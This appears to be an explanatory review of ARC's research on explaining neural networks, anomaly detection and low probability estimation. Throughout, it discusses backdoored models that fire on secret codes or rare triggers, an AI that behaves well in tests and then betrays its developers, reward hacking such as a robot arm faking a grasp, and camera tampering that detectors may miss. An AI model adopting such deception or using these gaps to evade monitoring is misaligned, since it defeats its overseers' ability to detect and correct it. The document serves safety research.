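The preference for simple facts also leaves open how far to simplify. Matolcsi feared that a search for short explanations would use up its resources deriving the fall of apples and the orbit of the Moon from gravity. ARC concedes that it still has to decide which facts about the data to model. It proposes to learn them as M did, by gradient descent on a prediction loss, so the search would not need to find gravity if M did without it. ARC expects to cover at least everything M could have learned if it learns everything about the environment that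 is needed to predict M's loss.

Some data have no simple description. If someone draws a function f at random and publishes pairs of x and f(x), ARC agrees that no description is shorter than the list of pairs. For the 1,000 pictures labelled by coin tosses, the description of the data would be the list of labels, and the remaining task would be to show from the weights that the network reproduces that list. ARC doesn't expect this to be typical of dangerous models. A model has to do interesting internal work before it can be misaligned, and ARC expects the results of planning, memory and inference to follow from a much shorter description of the data.

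A list can also look random without being random. A program with a 256-bit secret key can generate a million labels that nobody without the key can distinguish from coin tosses in any feasible amount of time. The shortest description of the labels is a few hundred bits plus the program, but in practice someone without the key has to store all million labels. A useful measure of simplicity therefore has to account for how much computation the observer can do.

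### Sophistication and its limits

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't do this, because it sets no limit on how long the shortest program may run. As *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) points out, it also counts meaningful structure and irreducible randomness together.

Sophistication, which counts only the description of a set to which the object belongs, separates the two. In its simplest form, the sophistication of a string x is the smallest K(S) for which

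K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c.

Here S is a set that contains x, |S| is its number of members, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that describes it. K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that picks out x once S is known. The condition requires x to be a typical member of S, meaning that no shortcut for picking it out saves more than c bits.

ARC couldn't use sophistication directly. Nobody can compute it in general, and *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) points out that even approximating it means solving two linked problems: finding the best set and finding the best way to pick out x within it. *m-sophistication* (2010) notes that the result is also unstable when c changes. The usual fix, coarse sophistication, adds c to the total to penalize larger allowances.

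Sophistication also sets no limit on computing time. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) relates it to logical depth, which is how long it takes to generate a string from one of its nearly shortest descriptions. After a suitable rescaling, the two differ by at most an amount proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. A string is therefore highly sophisticated only if generating it from its short descriptions takes an extremely long time. AlphaZero's weights are not highly sophisticated, because a short program can reproduce them by repeating the training.

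### What a limited observer can learn

For a version with a time limit, Winer refers to the work of Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity of the data and the second their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this much computing time can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

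Labels from a secret key provably have almost the maximum entropy and practically no epiplexity for any observer limited to a feasible amount of time.

They also trained language models on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The models were given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, the models learned to do this quickly, and the data contained little of either quantity. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the data looked entirely random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

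All three rules fit into a table with eight entries, and the final row can be computed from the first. But an observer with limited computing power would have to record the results of rule 30 as brute facts. Whether something counts as data or computation therefore depends partly on how much the observer can compute. ARC can accept this for computations in the outside world, but has ruled it out for those inside the network.

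The measure counts "Obama follows Barack" as structure, though. Suppose storing an athlete's name and sport takes 30 bits, and knowing the sport saves 1.6 bits each time the athlete comes up. Storing the entry saves bits overall once the athlete appears 19 times. The entry then counts as structure, however arbitrary it is, while the sport of an athlete who appears twice counts as noise. This matches what networks tend to memorise, but it doesn't show which stored facts have a deeper reason.

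Another experiment shows how this measure differs from the one ARC needs. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the current one. They gave the network only part of the table of probabilities. To predict well, it had to look up the probabilities it was given and infer the rest from the sequence so far. The program that generated the data did no inference. Epiplexity includes the strategy for inferring probabilities as well as the facts about the source, so it was highest when the network had to both look up and infer probabilities.

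ARC would want to treat that strategy as part of the network to be explained, not as a fact about the data. Epiplexity separates what can be learned from what looks random, but it includes facts about the data and methods for using them in the same program. For ordinary text, the best such program known is a large language model. If an adequate description of text has to be about as complex as M, we can't reject a claim about the data just because it is as complex as M. ARC has to hope that a much smaller description is enough to derive M's behaviour.

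Some evidence supports the idea that the structure is small compared with the data. Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for web text, chess games and small images, and epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total in each case. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels. Text had the most structure of the three.

These estimates come from training runs. The quick method adds up the amount by which the loss on each new piece of data exceeds the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. A more rigorous method trains a second network on text generated by the first. It typically gives a figure several times smaller, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. An error of that size would hardly matter when comparing the fact about Obama with a description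 of all of M, but it would matter in closer comparisons. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally provides a signal that takes little compute and that gradient descent could follow. ARC would need such a signal to favour simple facts during training.

### Text that AI systems wrote or selected

Winer claims that nothing has optimised nature's parameters to fool us, except in data poisoning, where someone plants material in the training data to influence the model. The exception may have to be much wider, because text written by a language model is a sample of that model's behaviour. If we use that text to predict what the model will write next, we are doing what ARC forbids for networks, even if we classify the result as a fact about the data.

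Developers also let models produce their own training material. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses epiplexity to study this kind of training and argues that a model keeps improving only if it keeps generating material whose structure is complex enough to be worth learning but simple enough for it to learn. The input distribution then depends on the model's weights and changes during training, so one can't measure it once and treat it as fixed.

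Selection causes a milder version of the problem. If a company uses an older version of M to discard prompts that led to bad answers, the data really have been filtered by something like M, so the description that ARC considers too complicated for any learner to adopt would be roughly correct.

Planted facts can be as short as the one about Obama, so simplicity offers little protection against them. Suppose an AI system that helps write the training data adds a rare phrase always followed by harmful instructions. ARC's method could learn this association from the data and derive that the network has learned it too. But it would take the phrase's frequency from the sample, and someone who knows the phrase can use it as often as they like.

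A secret key makes the problem worse. Suppose M recognises 64-bit codes that only the holder of the key can produce, and one prompt in a thousand contains such a code. The codes look random to anyone without the key. If we describe them that way, we will estimate that a given string is valid about once in 2⁶⁴ cases, so M should almost never react. The key may well be in M's weights, but we can't use them if we describe the data without M, as we had to do to keep the filter from looking simple.

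In principle, ARC could treat an AI author as part of the computation and explain it along with M. This would require the author's weights, probably a record of its training, and a description of the data it learned from. Nobody has any of these for web pages of unknown origin.

### What ARC has tried so far

ARC has hardly started on this part of its agenda. Winer wrote in June 2026 that it had spent "very little time" thinking concretely about real data. He thought that within a few months the problem had gone from one ARC didn't know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions it hadn't got around to. He would like academics to take on some of these, but says the questions currently require too much background.

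The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists no posts that test the proposal on a network trained on real data. Most of its published successes with whole networks are for networks with random weights. Matolcsi, whose objections prompted much of this, thanked ARC for its answers but said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with them.

In the discussion of *returning to arc*, Christiano assigns observable real-world phenomena to "phase 2" of the project. He defends this order because he thinks ARC is already concentrating on the hard part. If the agenda fails, he thinks it will probably also fail on networks in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter. He expects ARC could test the split between data and network fairly quickly once it can explain networks whose inputs are exactly defined, but it can't yet explain even the simplest of these.

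## What do unexplained patterns do to methods for detecting dangerous behaviour?

Christiano writes in *returning to arc* that the purpose of ARC's explanations is to detect and address misalignment. ARC has worked on two methods for this. Mechanistic anomaly detection means explaining why a model behaves well in training, then flagging any later input on which it seems to behave well for a different reason. Low probability estimation means predicting how often a model will do something too rare to appear in tests. Unexplained patterns make anomaly detection raise false alarms or miss real anomalies, and they can make the error in a probability estimate larger than the probability itself.

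### The same output for another reason

Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalls that OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* raises the same problem with the diamond in the vault, where the cameras may show the same picture after a theft.

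Neyman's doctoral thesis contains a much smaller example. A circuit reads three numbers, a, b and c. It outputs 1 if b is at least as large as both a and c, or if a equals c. (One way to compute this is to check whether the larger of a and b equals the larger of b and c.)

Suppose b is the largest number in every training input, as in (3, 9, 5). The circuit always outputs 1 for these inputs because both comparisons return b. If it then receives (7, 2, 7), it still outputs 1, but this time both comparisons return 7 because a equals c. The usual explanation doesn't apply, so an anomaly detector should flag this input.

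It should not flag (3, 900, 5), because the output is 1 for the usual reason, even though 900 may be far larger than any number in training. Ordinary outlier detection, by contrast, looks for unusual inputs or activations whether or not they change the reason for the output.

The explanation assumes that b is the largest number in the training inputs, which is a fact about the data that we can't get from the circuit. The alarm goes off because this doesn't hold for the new input. Anomaly detection therefore has to accept some facts about the data, and its results depend on which ones it accepts.

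### False alarms and missed causes

Suppose one training input in 10,000 has a equal to c, with b smaller than both, for a harmless reason such as two sensors measuring the same thing. Including this case improves a short explanation very little, so a search for one may well leave it out. If it does, and the circuit handles ten million inputs a day, there will be about 1,000 false alarms daily.

We can stop these false alarms by adding "or a equals c" to the explanation, but the detector will then also miss an intruder who copies the first sensor's reading into the second. The two cases differ only in why a equals c, and the reason lies outside the circuit. If we go further and accept "the circuit outputs 1" without explanation, no input that produces a 1 can count as an anomaly.

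A language model has memorised a huge number of facts that it rarely uses, so the choice of what to include in an explanation of its behaviour comes up constantly. A question about an obscure athlete will trigger a false alarm if the explanation leaves these facts out, but a harmful habit may go undetected if the explanation allows anything the model has learned from its data.

Matolcsi objects that anomaly detection may raise false alarms in new situations. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but it is unclear whether it stays there for the usual reason. His colleagues at ARC agreed that a detector built only from examples would probably flag such a case. They expected this to happen only in outlandish situations, whereas he expected false alarms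 whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He added that the disagreement might not mean much, since nobody had an algorithm to argue about.

He also worried about the opposite error, in which the detector misses dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model behaves well in tests because this helps it gain power, then betrays its developers because that now helps it more. If the explanation for its good behaviour is that the model does whatever gains it power, the same explanation covers the betrayal, so the detector doesn't flag it. A person who could read that explanation would be alarmed long before the betrayal, but ARC doesn't require its explanations to be readable.

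The robot arm shows a related weakness. It learned its trick during training, so an explanation of its training behaviour would include the trick as the normal way to succeed. The training data would have to be varied enough to prevent false alarms yet contain no misbehaviour, which Matolcsi thinks is probably impossible. Even a correctly detected anomaly may be harmless. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed how to relate anomalies to bad behaviour as one of the core problems.

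### Attempts to pin down the anomaly

ARC often studied an easier version of the problem, which it calls safe distillation. Developers train a fast, untrusted model U to give the same answers as a slow, trusted model T. An anomaly is any input on which U's answer differs from the one T would give, so there is no dispute about whether a case involving nanobots counts. The detector has to detect the disagreement in about the time U takes to run, so it can't run T to check.

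This could be possible in principle, because U must contain whatever it normally uses to reach T's answers. The rough plan, as Matolcsi understood it, was to match parts of U with parts of T that do the same job. He thinks this is hopeless in some cases. If T plays chess by searching every possible continuation and U is a neural network, they may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which neurons would correspond to which parts of the search. If the models can search the web, their agreement also depends on what is on the web, which is again a fact about the data.

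ARC's other proposal is to detect tampering by looking for parts of a plan that would lead to contradictory camera images if carried out alone. Suppose an AI plans to tamper with two cameras, and we predict what would happen if it carried out only half of its plan. One camera would show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If the AI is honestly guarding the diamond, leaving out half of its actions might let a thief in, but both cameras would show the same thing.

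Matolcsi found this clever but saw several gaps. In one, a robber might try to tamper with both cameras while the AI defends them. If we leave out the defence of one camera, the images contradict each other, and the detector flags an honest AI. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness but had no solution.

An AI could also hire people to do the tampering. If we remove the hiring from the plan, nobody tampers with the cameras and the images agree. ARC's possible remedy was to remove parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera", instead of parts of the plan. But an explanation of honest guarding also relies on facts such as the strength of gravity, and Matolcsi had no idea what images to expect without them. To use the method, we would again need to know which facts to leave alone.

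Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. These used models' internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from those in training. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such techniques may be good enough when little is at stake. The detectors didn't use explanations of the kind ARC wants, so the results are only indirect evidence about its proposal.

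By 2026 anomaly detection had become an optional part of ARC's plan. ARC's Michael Winer writes that, if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing what the developers wanted). But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't say how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, though he describes the work as "mostly on the back burner".

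### Estimating what no test has shown

Low probability estimation takes an input distribution, a model and a definition of a catastrophe, and estimates how likely the catastrophe is. It doesn't require deciding what counts as the usual reason.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the abnormal behaviour in a test, we would need fake newspaper articles from 2032 good enough to convince the model. With a good low probability estimator, we would only need a distribution of articles that includes some convincing ones.

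Suppose we fill in three details of an article at random, such as the president's name, each with 1,000 possible values, and only one combination triggers the bad behaviour. A random article will then trigger it once in a billion cases, too rarely for us to see it. But the network might contain three neurons, each active only when one detail has the right value, and behave badly only when all three are active. An estimator that found this structure could calculate the probability of bad behaviour by multiplying the probabilities that each neuron is active, as in ARC's example of a catastrophe with three conditions.

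Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well simple methods work on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They replaced the catastrophe with a harmless event, in which the model gives one chosen token the highest score as the next token. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon and random English words. In each, the tokens were drawn independently.

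For every model and distribution, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, which gives only about four occurrences of the rarest tokens. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target.

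Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more common, then corrects for the change. An input that is 100 times as likely under the new distribution counts 1/100 as much. One method adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, which lets it find combinations of tokens that together produce the target.

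The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations. Quadratic logit decomposition, which ARC devised, splits the final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 real inputs give about 4.3 billion synthetic sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets that produce the target token, and a sorting technique makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. The last method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

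Both forms of importance sampling did better than ARC's decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve barely beat guessing the same constant for every token. Adjusting tokens separately worked best in the smaller models, and the random walk worked best in the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

Matolcsi calls this a negative result for ARC because the method inspired by its ideas performed worse than the baseline, though he doesn't consider such early experiments conclusive. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the decomposition because it doesn't have to find an input that triggers the event. They point out that nobody can find an input that produces a given output of the hash function SHA-256, but we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. Training a model against examples found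 by importance sampling is also essentially ordinary adversarial training, whereas the decomposition might offer something new.

### What the independence assumption missed

A later study used the same models and tokens as Wu and Hilton but scored the estimates differently. Wu and Hilton's score was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. It gives a penalty of about 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

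*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. Without the adjustment, both forms of importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. ARC's decomposition avoided this but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

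This overestimation shows how an unexplained pattern can bias a method's estimates. Two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, for instance if both tend to be extreme on the same inputs. Language models' activations are known to have occasional extreme values, and Parulekar and Liu think this structure distorts the estimates. The distortion matters most for rare events because they depend on the extremes.

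Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into several less rare steps. It first estimates how often the target token's score comes within some distance of the highest score, then how often it comes closer still in those cases, and so on. Eight steps with a probability of 1/10 each give 10⁻⁸. On average, the estimates were closer to the truth than ARC's, but they varied more. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, the new method did better in the one- and four-layer models and about equally well in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, ARC's method did better because its errors tend to be overestimates.

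The new method still has this problem. It must assume a distribution for the activations, and its default version also treats their coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a mismatch between the assumed distribution and the real activations.

### When the signal is smaller than the error

Correlations in the data can cause even larger errors. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are assumed to be independent, the probability of all three occurring together is 8 × 10⁻¹², but the true figure could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁴. That figure depends on how people write, and the model's weights don't necessarily contain this information.

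In 2025 ARC's position was that the estimate only had to be as good as the model's own information. Matolcsi found this reasonable for catching a scheming model, which must have some expectation of when it will get an opportunity. But he thought it was of little use for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model probably has no information about how often users will provoke such behaviour. Under ARC's 2026 proposal, researchers would learn the correlation from real prompts, but two examples of each property are far too few to measure that correlation.

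Low probability estimation is also meant to improve models. ARC wants to train a model so that its estimated probability of catastrophe falls, while an adversary searches for input distributions on which the estimate is high. But if the catastrophe is rare enough, it may get lost in the error from everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model would carry out a harmful plan on one input in a trillion, and unexplained but harmless behaviour adds one in a million to the estimate:

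10⁻⁶ + 10⁻¹² = 0.000001000001

Removing the plan would lower this estimate by one part in a million, so training would put almost no pressure on the model to remove it. Training might instead lower the estimate by changing whatever causes the error, leaving the plan intact.

The error is sometimes smaller. Cumulant propagation estimated the probability of rare events in random networks fairly accurately, but those networks had no learned structure that the method could fail to account for.

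Sometimes even a perfect estimate would be too small to help. Matolcsi recalls an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can easily check the factors when they appear, but the developers can't produce them in advance. If each factor has 1,024 bits, a random string of that length has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of them. ARC acknowledged that it would need a more sophisticated version of the method for such cases, and Matolcsi knew of no proposal for one.

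Hilton's talk suggests a possible way around this. One might define a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs whose hash is a long string of zeros", even if nobody can produce an example. One could also define "prompts that contain a factor of RSA-2048", and the catastrophe would be common on that distribution. But somebody would have to think of the trigger first, and Hilton says only that an estimator might be able to handle such a definition.

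Matolcsi's largest doubt was whether the estimates could ever be good enough for realistic questions. One such question is how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words ending with "I want to kill you" when given ten random words from a dictionary. He considers a reliable estimate clearly impossible because there are so many unlikely ways for a text to end like that. ARC again replied that the estimate need only be as good as the model's own information.

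ARC has nevertheless kept low probability estimation at the centre of its plan. After the language-model experiments, Hilton's team turned to theory and simpler networks, which led to the matching sampling principle. In Winer's 2026 account of the plan, researchers record structure as training adds it, use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. He says the estimator will have to be adversarially robust, because the training that makes the model safer will also exploit any mistake in the estimate.
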